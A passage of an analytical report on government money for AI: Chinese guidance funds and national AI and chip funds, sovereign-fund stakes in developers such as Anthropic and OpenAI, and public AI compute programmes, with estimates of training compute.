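The Shanghai total isn't an AI figure either. Six of the sub-funds are for AI, four are for chips and seven are for biomedicine.

National funds can also be double-counted. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes a 100 billion yuan venture capital fund that China's planning agency and finance ministry launched after the national AI fund. It has three regional sub-funds of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each. Adding the parent and the sub-funds gives at least 190 billion, which is too high because it counts the parent's money in the sub-funds twice. The true amount may still be above 100 billion if the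 sub-funds raised money from outside.

### Targets, money raised and money invested

The largest published figures are fundraising targets. Luong and colleagues found that 1,741 guidance funds had a combined target of 11 trillion yuan in early 2020 and had raised 4.76 trillion (43%). Wei and colleagues used the same commercial database, Zero2IPO, and counted 1,849 funds with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan at the end of 2021. Only 26% of these funds had reached their targets, but the share of the money raised could be higher, because a fund that had raised 90% of its target would still count as having missed it.

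More of the money stalls before it reaches a company. Wei and colleagues found that only 633 of the funds, or 34%, had made even one investment. The true share is probably higher, because they acknowledge that their database may not cover every investment, and a missing record can make an active fund look idle. National auditors who checked 36 funds in 11 provinces found that six, or 17%, had never invested, compared with 66% in Wei and colleagues' data. But the auditors' sample was small and consisted of provincial venture capital funds, which may be better run than the average city or county fund.

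The shortfalls vary by region. The executive whom Wei and colleagues interviewed estimated that governments in rich coastal provinces could raise up to 70% of a fund's target, while some northern ones offered no more than 10% and left the rest to the manager. The best venture capital firms could raise money elsewhere, so they had little reason to accept the conditions attached to government money. Even wealthy cities had funds that did nothing. In 2021, Shenzhen closed 19 inactive sub-funds and took back the 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them.

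A recorded investment may also have little to do with technology. Auditors in Shandong reported in 2016 that nearly 2 billion yuan of guidance fund money had gone into loans and financial products.

Even the amount raised depends on the database. The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China* cites Zero2IPO's figures of 1,686 funds and 4 trillion yuan for June 2019, and a rival database, ChinaVenture, with 1,311 funds and 2 trillion. ChinaVenture has 22% fewer funds but half the money, so it must either leave out some very large funds or count the money at a later stage. Li and Ban give a more recent figure of 13 trillion yuan, which they call target size in their text and accumulated capital in a footnote. Leia Wang puts committed capital at 7.7 trillion.

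All of these totals cover every sector. Leia Wang also reports that nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. It would be a poor estimate of AI investment to take a quarter of the 7.7 trillion yuan total, or about 1.9 trillion, because some of the committed money has not reached any company and an AI-related firm may do a lot of other business. The totals also build up over many years and include money from outside the budget, so they aren't comparable to an annual US budget figure.

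### Guangzhou's 20 billion yuan AI fund

In April 2026, the southern city of Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) fund for its AI industry. The city government will contribute at most 35% of the money, and the city and district governments together at most 40% (Song 2026, *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*). The first phase has three sub-funds of 0.5 to 3 billion yuan each.

If the caps apply to the whole 20 billion, the city's budget will supply at most 7 billion, and the city and districts together at most 8 billion. Other investors would have to supply the remaining 12 billion or more. A city finance official described the plan as a small government investment that would attract large private capital, but some of the other investors may well be state-owned. Guangzhou's government-owned companies already run more than 500 funds. The public share could therefore be well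 above the 40% maximum from government budgets.

The first phase is much smaller than the headline figure. Its three sub-funds, at 0.5 to 3 billion yuan each, total 1.5 to 9 billion yuan. The announced terms don't make clear how the caps work, so the share that is budget money is uncertain. The table gives two possibilities. The second assumes that the parent fund supplies half of each sub-fund, which is an invented figure.

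| | Smallest sub-funds, billion yuan | Largest sub-funds, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of the three sub-funds | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Most budget money, if the 40% cap applies to each sub-fund | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Most budget money, if the cap applies to the parent fund and the parent supplies half of each sub-fund | 0.3 | 1.8 |

A fund with a headline size of 20 billion yuan might therefore start with less than 1 billion from the budget. The city also requires the money to earn at least 4% a year, which favours companies that already have customers. This fits Guangzhou's aim of becoming a centre for "vertical" models, which serve particular industries. The city isn't trying to build a frontier model with this fund.

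It is harder to measure how much the city's other funds invest in AI. Nearly 200 of the 500 have AI as one of their main investment areas, and together they hold over 160 billion yuan. But a fund can have several main areas, so the amount for AI could be far smaller. The Chinese investment news site 投资界 reported in *广州产业发展基金出资了* (2026) that Guangzhou's Industrial Development Fund has its own target of 20 billion yuan and chose a manager in November. Adding this to the AI fund's target gives 40 billion, but that total would count some money twice if the industrial fund is one of the AI fund's investors.

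### The national AI fund

China's main dedicated fund for AI is the 60 billion yuan National AI Industry Investment Fund, worth $8.2 billion when the industry and finance ministries set it up in January 2025. The ministries set up the fund, but the money could come from the budget, from state banks and companies, or from another national fund. If it comes from another national fund, that fund's total would already include it.

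On 19 October 2026, Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's science and technology department, told a press conference that the fund had invested in a number of high-quality projects. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) gives no total but lists the three direct investments that are public, in DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Kling AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, develop large language models. Kling AI, part of the video company Kuaishou, makes a video-generation model.

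| Company | The fund's investment | Value of the company after the round | The fund's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 0.98 billion yuan | 350 billion yuan | About 0.28%, calculated from the other two figures |
| Moonshot AI | Not disclosed | $35 billion | Unknown |
| Kling AI | 1.4 billion yuan | About 123 billion yuan, calculated from the share | About 1.14% |

The two disclosed amounts total 2.38 billion yuan, or 4% of the fund. Even if the fund had also bought 1% of Moonshot at the round's price, the total would be under 5 billion yuan. The fund may have put more into sub-funds, which the list of direct investments doesn't cover. It has probably also committed money that it hasn't yet paid. When TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reported the Kling deal on 1 September, the company had signed agreements with the fund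 and a second investor, which is the commitment stage.

These very small shares give the fund almost no votes, though an investment agreement can include other rights, such as access to information. The investment may be more valuable to DeepSeek as a signal that the central government supports the company.

The investments also don't fit the fund's stated purpose very well. Leia Wang describes the fund as explicitly aimed at early-stage companies across the AI supply chain, from data and computing to robots and self-driving cars. DeepSeek had not taken outside money before, but its value of 350 billion yuan was far too high for an early-stage company. Moonshot was on its sixth lettered funding round. The fund is more relevant to tracking frontier AI than its stated purpose suggests, because all three of its publicly known direct stakes are in leading model developers.

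### The national chip fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", is more than 11 times the size of the national AI fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, which began in 2014, then 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, for a total of about 687 billion. The first phase beat its target of 120 billion, so a large central fund can avoid the shortfalls that are common among local ones, though this one relied on state money. A commentary that Luong and colleagues quote lists the finance ministry, a state development bank's investment company and the national tobacco company as the three largest shareholders, and lists no private investors.

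The fund matters for AI because US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. Leia Wang links the third phase to plans for making more AI chips and more of the equipment that produces them. But the fund supports the whole chip industry, including makers of memory chips and chips for ordinary electronics. By 2019, 67% of its investments had gone to chip manufacturing of all kinds. It's better to report the fund on its own line, because counting all 687 billion as AI investment would be a large overstatement, and leaving it out would miss the state's main effort to relieve the shortage of AI chips. The fund also invests in local funds, including one for chips in Shanghai, so adding their totals to its own would count some of the money twice.

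### A bubble, or industrial policy that tolerates waste?

State money for AI has grown quickly since early 2025, and so have the prices investors pay for AI companies. According to Leia Wang, many people in Chinese finance think this is a bubble. Valuations have risen faster than revenues, and most of the money is going to a few fashionable kinds of company. Many of these companies have no clear route to profit. One venture capitalist compared the market to a children's game in which players pass a flower around until a drum stops. Investors buy at high prices because they expect to sell to someone else before prices fall.

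Guidance funds could make this worse. They are supposed to invest for the long term, with nominal terms of 15 to 20 years, but Leia Wang finds that they usually work to much shorter horizons. Local governments also copy one another's investments. In 2016 a Chinese financial official warned that if every province invested in the same industries, such as biotechnology, there would be excess capacity within three years. Local governments have copied one another in AI too, and some Chinese data centres now stand idle.

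The most dramatic evidence for a bubble is weak. Chinese commentators cite roughly 80,000 AI companies that have dissolved or deregistered in two years, but the industry ministry counted only about 6,600 AI companies nationwide in June 2026. The two figures must be based on very different definitions, and many of the 80,000 probably had little to do with developing AI.

The growing share of state money is also ambiguous, because it could mean that other investors withdrew, without the state investing much more. The state supplied 82% of new capital for venture funds in 2024, but total fundraising that year was the lowest in almost a decade. Foreign investors had been leaving because of tensions with the United States, and new Chinese rules had cut off important sources of private money.

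Leia Wang accepts that the market may be due for a correction, but thinks what looks like a bubble is more likely the result of industrial policy. China also used state capital to build its solar and electric car industries. On this reading, the government funds more companies than the market can support because it doesn't know in advance which will succeed. Most of them fail, and the government accepts the losses in order to get a few strong ones.

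The memory chip company CXMT is a successful example. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* describes how the city of Hefei's investment company started with 10 million yuan in 2016, when CXMT had no products or customers. It took shares instead of giving a grant, so it could profit if CXMT succeeded. CXMT went public in 2026 in an $8.6 billion share sale. However, this is a single case, chosen after it had succeeded. Wei and colleagues think successes probably make up a small percentage of all guidance funds.

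Cheng and colleagues found that in the cities that the 2014 law pushed hardest from subsidies towards government venture capital, fewer new companies started, but the new ones had more capital, and both patents and private venture investment increased. An earlier study by Beraja and co-authors also found that government funds tend to choose weaker companies, which then grow strongly. These results support the idea that the funds can be useful despite their waste, although Cheng's study compares them with subsidies rather than with no support, and covers all industries. Li and Ban's review of Chinese research similarly calls the funds a "good enough" solution. RAND expects state support to help Chinese AI companies compete with American ones despite the waste, but attributes most of the industry's growth to private firms.

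The two readings can both be right. Investors may be paying too much for AI companies while the state still gets the industry it wants. The readings differ on how much will be left if prices collapse, and solar and electric cars may be poor precedents for AI. A solar factory can keep producing panels under a new owner after a bankruptcy. A model developer's main assets are its staff and its models, and a model can be out of date within months. The staff could take their knowledge to another company, so some of the value would survive, but the fund that paid for it would have nothing to sell.

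## Which other states own shares in AI companies, and what do they get for them?

The United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore all own parts of leading American AI developers. They invest through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings or resource income, or through companies that those funds back. Their known stakes are small, but some are worth billions of dollars. China's national AI fund also bought a small stake, 0.28% of DeepSeek. The United States, Britain, France and the EU mostly put public money into companies at home.

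### The Gulf and Singapore funds

Abu Dhabi's MGX has the widest holdings. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), it owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). The AI company G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala set up MGX in 2024, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs it. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund backs the AI company Humain, which has invested in xAI. Singapore's two state investors, GIC and Temasek, both own shares in Anthropic.

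Developers usually announce a funding round's total and name the main investors, but not what each one paid. Anthropic did this for its $30 billion round in February and its $65 billion round in May (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Round | State-linked investors | Their own contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI, $40 billion | MGX | Only the round total is known |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, $13 billion | GIC, QIA | Only the round total is known |
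| January 2026 | xAI, $20 billion | MGX, QIA, Humain | Humain announced $3 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, $30 billion | GIC, MGX, QIA, Temasek | Only the round total is known |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, $65 billion | GIC, MGX, Temasek | Only the round total is known |

QIA may also belong in the last row. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA took part in the round, but Anthropic named only "significant investors", so QIA may have invested too little to be named.

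Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’* cites a Bloomberg report that Singapore's GIC invested more than $4.5 billion in total in Anthropic over three rounds. The stake was worth about $15 billion at the price of Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026. The three rounds raised $108 billion, so GIC supplied a little over 4% of the money, even though it led one round and co-led another. A lead investor helps to set the terms but doesn't necessarily provide most of the money, so GIC's (2026) announcement that it had led a $30 billion round doesn't mean that Singapore invested $30 billion.

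MGX's stake in Anthropic is harder to estimate. Gulf News puts its paper gain at about $20 billion after the IPO, so the stake must be worth more than that, or at least about 1% of the company, but we can't tell from the gain what MGX paid. Some of the money MGX invests comes from outside the UAE. In 2026 it closed a fund of nearly $50 billion with contributions from sovereign funds, pension funds and other institutions around the world, according to Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*. If a fund like that buys shares in a developer, much of the profit belongs to the outside investors.

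The same problem affects infrastructure deals. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026) reports that MGX joined a group that agreed in October 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centres for about $40 billion. That is the price of the whole company, and MGX is one of several buyers. MGX is also planning a large AI campus in France with Nvidia, the developer Mistral and the French public investment bank Bpifrance, so the project involves two states.

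### Public shareholdings in the United States and Europe

The US government owns 9.9% of Intel, a much larger percentage than any of these funds is known to own of a frontier developer, but the stake gives it very little say in the company. According to Intel's August 2025 announcement of the deal, the government has no board seat or special rights to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, which ordinary shareholders don't have to do. In December 2025 the Commerce Department also signed a letter of intent to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup that develops lasers for chipmaking, in return for shares.

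The US government doesn't yet own part of a frontier AI developer. OpenAI has discussed giving it a 5% stake, but the administration and Anthropic had held no such talks by July 2026, according to a Reuters source in The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that large AI firms give the government 50% of their shares and seats on their boards. A 5% stake would mainly give the public some of the profits, while Sanders's plan could give the government control of the companies.

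Britain has a Sovereign AI Unit that can invest in companies, and in June 2025 the government promised it up to £500 million over several years. Matt Clifford proposed the unit in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which he wrote for the government. He argued that Britain needs national AI champions partly to influence AI's values, safety and governance.

France invests through Bpifrance, which joined Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025. Mistral didn't publish how much Bpifrance put in. The Dutch chip equipment maker ASML said that it had put in €1.3 billion, so Bpifrance and all the other investors together put in at most €0.4 billion.

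The EU's InvestAI plan isn't mainly about owning shares, and most of its €200 billion isn't public money:

| Part of the plan | € billion | Whose money it is |
|---|---|---|
| Headline total | 200 | Public and private combined |
| European AI Champions Initiative | 150 | Pledges from companies and investors |
| The Commission's top-up | 50 | Starts with existing EU programmes, with the full breakdown unclear |
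| Part of the top-up meant for AI Gigafactories | 20 | EU, member states and private partners |
| Most the EU could pay towards €20 billion of Gigafactories | 3.4 | EU budget, at the legal limit of 17% of capital costs |

The last row is a calculation that assumes the whole €20 billion goes on capital costs. Member states could add more public money. Warso and Keseru found little detail about how the companies and investors behind the €150 billion will choose or fund projects, so it is safest to treat that sum as private money the EU hopes for. The Commission planned to build the fund in layers, with EU money absorbing some of the risk to attract private investors. The public could therefore bear losses without getting more control in return.

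### What a shareholder can obtain

An investor can negotiate for several things besides a share of the profits:

| Right | What it gives the investor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | A vote on the company's main decisions | Sanders's proposal for the US government |
| Board observer | A place at board meetings without a vote | Amazon has neither an observer nor a seat at Anthropic |
| Information rights | Accounts or plans that the public can't see | The US government got none at Intel |
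| Voting shares | A vote on matters that go to shareholders | Anthropic's Class A shares |
| Non-voting shares | Profits, but no vote | Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic |

States may also want a company to build in their country. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building Stargate UAE, OpenAI's first large data centre campus outside the United States, and in November 2026 OpenAI signed four more agreements with Abu Dhabi government bodies and companies. The campus may be linked to the investment in OpenAI by MGX, which G42 co-founded, but no published agreement makes one a condition of the other. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to build there, such as cheap land and power.

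Under Anthropic's share structure, a large investment can bring little power. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders jointly control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Class A shareholders have the other 49.9%, so state funds would lose to the founders even if they all voted the same way. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the board. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

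GIC's $15 billion stake is about 1% of Anthropic at the $1.5 trillion IPO valuation, or 1.4% counting only existing shares. If its shares are all Class A, they carry an estimated 1.2% or so of the votes on general matters, based on the prospectus figures. Amazon owns about ten times as much of the company but has no votes.

### Reading the documents

A funding announcement can overstate new money even when the total is correct. Anthropic's $65 billion round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, so the new money was at most $50 billion. The lists of investors in these announcements also don't show what rights each investor has. The prospectus is a better source for that, because it sets out the share classes and any control that large shareholders have.

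Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name investors who hold less than 5% and aren't selling shares in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. At the IPO price, 5% of Anthropic's existing shares was worth about $54 billion, more than three times GIC's whole stake. The public also can't see most private agreements between a company and its investors, and can't always tell who is behind a fund that holds shares for others.

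The date of a figure also matters. In October, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reported, citing the filing, that Amazon's stake was capped at 12%. A month later, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* cited an amended filing and put Amazon's stake after the IPO at 14.7%. It also reported that Amazon had chosen not to waive its cap, so either the cap changed or the two percentages use different share counts.

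### Anthropic's argument over Gulf money

In 2024 Anthropic turned down Saudi money, citing national security. That year a UAE firm became a shareholder by buying part of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX's stake. A company has less control over who buys existing shares than over who invests in a new funding round.

In a leaked message to staff in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). He accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it", but he thought that refusing to let any bad person profit was a difficult principle to run a business on.

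His main reason was the cost of staying at the frontier. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up without that money. According to Particle.news' summary of the message, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, he also planned to limit the risk by accepting only narrow, purely financial investments. On that view, a Gulf government could make money from Anthropic without gaining power over its technology.

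Futurism accused Anthropic of giving up its ethics for money. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the message with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper warned about authoritarian governments, focusing on China, but didn't mention that Abu Dhabi, an authoritarian monarchy, owned part of the company.

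The charge of inconsistency is stronger if Anthropic's worry is about who profits from AI than if it is about who controls the models and chips, because a small financial stake gives no control over either. But Amodei's prediction about enriching autocrats was right, since MGX has gained $20 billion.

It is less clear whether Anthropic needed the money. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. Anthropic could probably have done without MGX and QIA, unless they paid far more than GIC did. But it had also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the following years, and large reserves may have helped it get those contracts. Amodei couldn't have known in July 2025 how easy it would be to raise money in later rounds. Refusing the money wouldn't have kept Abu Dhabi out of frontier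 AI, since MGX had already invested in OpenAI.

### Does a stake buy influence over safety?

MGX's statement about supporting Anthropic's safety research repeats Anthropic's own plans. It lists the same three uses of the money as Anthropic's press release, in the same order and in almost the same words, so it isn't evidence that MGX asked for safety work or attached any condition.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives a better idea of how much pressure shareholders can apply. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept limits. Fortune (2026) found investors divided. Some welcomed the goodwill that Anthropic had earned, and one fund manager played down the loss of a contract worth only about 1% of annual revenue. Others worried that the government's decision to label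 Anthropic a supply-chain risk could drive away other customers. Anthropic challenged the label in court instead of giving way. This is only weak evidence about state funds, though, since a Gulf or Singaporean fund had no obvious reason to take the Pentagon's side.

The US government owns no shares in Anthropic, but it has affected the company far more through the law than the foreign state shareholders have. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required licences before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, explain that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. MGX, GIC and Temasek were shareholders by then, but users in Abu Dhabi and Singapore still lost access.

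Contracts can also provide more leverage than shares. Amazon has no vote at Anthropic, but it has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in stages, as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036. A state that supplied a developer's power or computing centres might gain similar leverage. GIC has taken a small step in this direction. One of its executives said it had helped with Anthropic's infrastructure needs and introduced Anthropic's managers to business leaders. This might make Anthropic more willing to listen to GIC, but it gives GIC no formal power.

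Other routes to influence are possible but undocumented. A company that expects to need more money might avoid upsetting an investor, though Anthropic has less reason to do so after raising about $81 billion in its IPO. MGX's chairman could raise security matters with American officials and with the companies MGX owns shares in. Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that the listing came as a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American firms. A stake may help to start such conversations, but changing a decision about whether a model is safe to release would take much more influence.

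*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The share structure is a good answer to the concern about investors' formal power, but not to the one about opacity. It also doesn't guarantee that whoever has control will use it for safety. thezvi considers the Long-Term Benefit Trust a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

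The known stakes are too small to give a state control over safety, and the published terms don't give it that control either. If Britain wants its Sovereign AI Unit to influence safety, as Clifford hoped, it will probably have to write that into its investment agreements, for example as a right to test models before release.

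## How much computing power do governments pay for?

In 2019, governments and universities owned about 60% of the known computing power in AI supercomputers. By early 2025 their share had fallen to about 15%, although their machines had become much faster. Counting machines avoids some of the problems with counting money, because funding figures can be targets or contract ceilings rather than money spent. But many owners keep their machines secret, and ownership shares miss the computing time on private machines that a lot of public money pays for.

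Researchers usually give the size of a system in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed.

### Finding the machines

Public purchases of computing power leave records. Tenders for computers that the EU helps to buy appear in its tender database, TED, and can show what a public body ordered long before the machine works. EuroHPC, the joint body that buys Europe's public supercomputers, also publishes annual accounts of what it has committed and paid, though Warso and Keseru note that these come out several months late.

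The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the Top500, is a poor guide to AI capacity. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, point out that owners choose whether to enter, and that Chinese owners stopped in 2022. The ranking also tests calculations with 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly use less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process. Japan's Fugaku and Microsoft's Eagle have similar scores on the test, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast at 8-bit work because Fugaku has no AI chips. The list can still help researchers count a machine's AI chips, because it often gives the total number of cores in those chips, which can be divided by the number of cores per chip.

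Company announcements cover many systems that never enter the ranking, but they can be vague. Amazon, for example, described some of its clusters as having "more than 4,000" chips.

If an owner doesn't disclose a site's computing power, analysts can estimate it from the electricity supply. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, uses satellite images, company statements and permits to estimate how much power a data centre can draw, then calculates how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies this method to a site in Inner Mongolia, where cooling equipment visible from above helps indicate the power supply. It estimates that the site can supply its computers with 170 megawatts, enough to run Huawei chips with the combined computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

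That conversion depends heavily on the type of chip. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.3 with its share of the rest of the server, so 170 megawatts could run about 133,000 of them. An analyst who assumed the site used H100s would overestimate its capacity by about 65%. Satellite images also can't show who paid for a building or who uses the machines inside.

### The falling public share

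Pilz and colleagues built the main public dataset of AI clusters, which Epoch AI maintains. They ran automated searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" over successive 12-day periods from 2019 to 2025. A language model picked out possible systems from more than 20,000 web pages, and the researchers checked these by hand. They also drew on the Top500 and other lists. A system qualified if it was at least 1% as fast as the largest one known when it began operating.

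| | Early 2019 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public owners (governments and universities) | About 60% | About 15% |
| Private owners | Under 40% | About 80% |
| Largest known system | Summit, at a US government laboratory | Colossus, owned by xAI |
| Its size in H100-equivalents | About 3,500 | 200,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year over this period, or about 34-fold in six years, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year, or almost 390-fold. A US government machine, Frontier, was still the largest in the dataset in June 2023, with about 14,600 H100-equivalents. That is about 1% of the size of the largest known site now, Colossus 2, which has 1.5 million according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

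The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of Google's own chips and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues think it covers governments much better than companies, so the true public share is probably below 15%. If the dataset included half of all public capacity but only a tenth of private capacity, for example, the true public share would be under 4%. These coverage rates are invented, but the dataset fairly clearly overstates the public share, at least outside China.

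The dataset also classifies systems mainly by owner. A system counts as public if a government or university owns it, and as public-private if it has both public and private owners or if a government provided more than 25% of the funding for a private project. Europe's planned gigafactories show how arbitrary this classification can be. If the EU paid its maximum of 17% and no other public money went in, a privately owned site would count as private. If member states added another 10%, the whole site would count as public-private, including the 73% that private investors paid for.

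### Why the number of clusters says little

Stanford HAI used Epoch AI's data to count public and public-private AI supercomputers up to 2025:

| Region | Clusters |
|---|---|
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
| North America | 41 |
| East Asia and Pacific, without China | 27 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

China has twice as many systems as North America, but its government doesn't necessarily have twice the computing power. The regional figures are cumulative counts, so a small machine from 2019 adds as much to the total as one with 20,000 modern chips. The minimum size for inclusion has risen from about 35 H100-equivalents in early 2019, which was 1% of the largest system at the time, to 1,000 for systems built after 2024.

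Upgrades can add to the count too. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), a cluster gets a new entry if its performance rises by more than 20% or if the owner replaces most of its chips. A university that expanded a machine twice could therefore have three entries. This is especially hard to check for Chinese systems, because Epoch AI hides their names and rounds their figures to one significant digit to protect its sources. A cluster of 14,000 H100-equivalents would appear as 10,000.

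Total capacity gives a very different ranking. In March 2025, all the American systems in the dataset, public and private, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents. The Chinese systems had 110,000 and the EU's had 50,000.

These totals depend on how chip speed is measured. Pilz and colleagues usually compare each chip's fastest mode with the H100's 8-bit speed, which makes chips without an 8-bit mode look slower. Comparing only 16-bit speeds puts the same Chinese systems at about 190,000 H100-equivalents and the American ones at about 920,000. This reduces the American lead from nearly eightfold to less than fivefold.

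Budgets don't reliably indicate capacity either. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to CNAS. Epoch AI counts each as roughly 2.5 H100s, so the cloud has about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The budget comes to around $350,000 per H100-equivalent, ten times the hardware cost at Colossus. Most of the money probably goes on other things, such as software and services.

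### From chips to a training run

Training a model takes a certain number of operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The number that a cluster can do is:

operations = chips × speed × utilisation × seconds

Speed is the most operations that a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, since chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. For 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation for 90 days:

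10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

That was enough for a frontier model in 2023. Leading models have used more than 10²⁵ operations since GPT-4 came out that year, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). By September 2025, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The cluster in the example would need four years to complete that run.

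Developers seldom publish how much computing they used to train their newest models, but Epoch AI finds that the amount used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest training runs have kept to that trend since Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would now use around 5 × 10²⁷ operations. This is a rough extrapolation, but a run of that size is physically possible. At 40% utilisation, it would take 1.6 million H100-equivalents running for 90 days, and Colossus 2 is about that size.

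A South Korean model, A.X K1, provides a check on the formula. The SK Telecom group trained it for about 73 days on 1,024 H200 chips, later increased to 1,536. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the formula gives 2.6 to 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A.X K1 has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which gives 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The group's chips therefore seem to have reached 20% to 30% utilisation rather than the 40% the formula assumes. Grok 4 used about 250 times as many operations as A.X K1.

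A developer needs far more computing power than its largest training run uses, because it also runs experiments and serves users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its computing that year went to serving users. SpaceXAI had the least computing power of the five developers covered, at about 615,000 H100-equivalents.

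### The main public programmes

The figures below come mostly from announcements that governments and operators made in 2025, so some of the planned machines may have started since.

| Programme | Chips running or on offer | Chips planned | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | About 24,000 in JUPITER, its largest machine, plus smaller sites | More AI factories, and gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each | Researchers, startups and small companies |
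| US Energy Department | About 44,000 in El Capitan and 38,000 in Frontier | 100,000 in Solstice and 10,000 in Equinox | Nuclear weapons scientists (El Capitan), researchers with approved projects (Frontier) |
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Shares of machines that agencies, universities and companies own | No single large machine | American researchers and teachers |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 in Isambard-AI, plus a smaller machine in Cambridge | 20 times the capacity by 2030 | Researchers and small companies |
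| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 on offer from private cloud companies | More rounds of bids from cloud companies | Startups, researchers and students |
| South Korea | A first purchase of about 13,000, arriving in stages | 50,000 | Companies, universities and national model projects |
| Japan | 6,128 in ABCI 3.0 | FugakuNEXT, around 2030 | Researchers and companies |

The numbers in the second column aren't directly comparable. Frontier has seven times as many chips as Isambard-AI but less than three times the computing power, because its chips are older. India's figure mixes different types of chip and counts those that cloud companies have offered to rent out at subsidised prices. The government hasn't necessarily bought these 38,000 chips, and customers may not be using all of them. The companies could presumably have rented many of them to other customers anyway.

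NAIRR allocates computing time, much of it on machines that already existed, so adding its capacity to the Energy Department's would count some chips twice.

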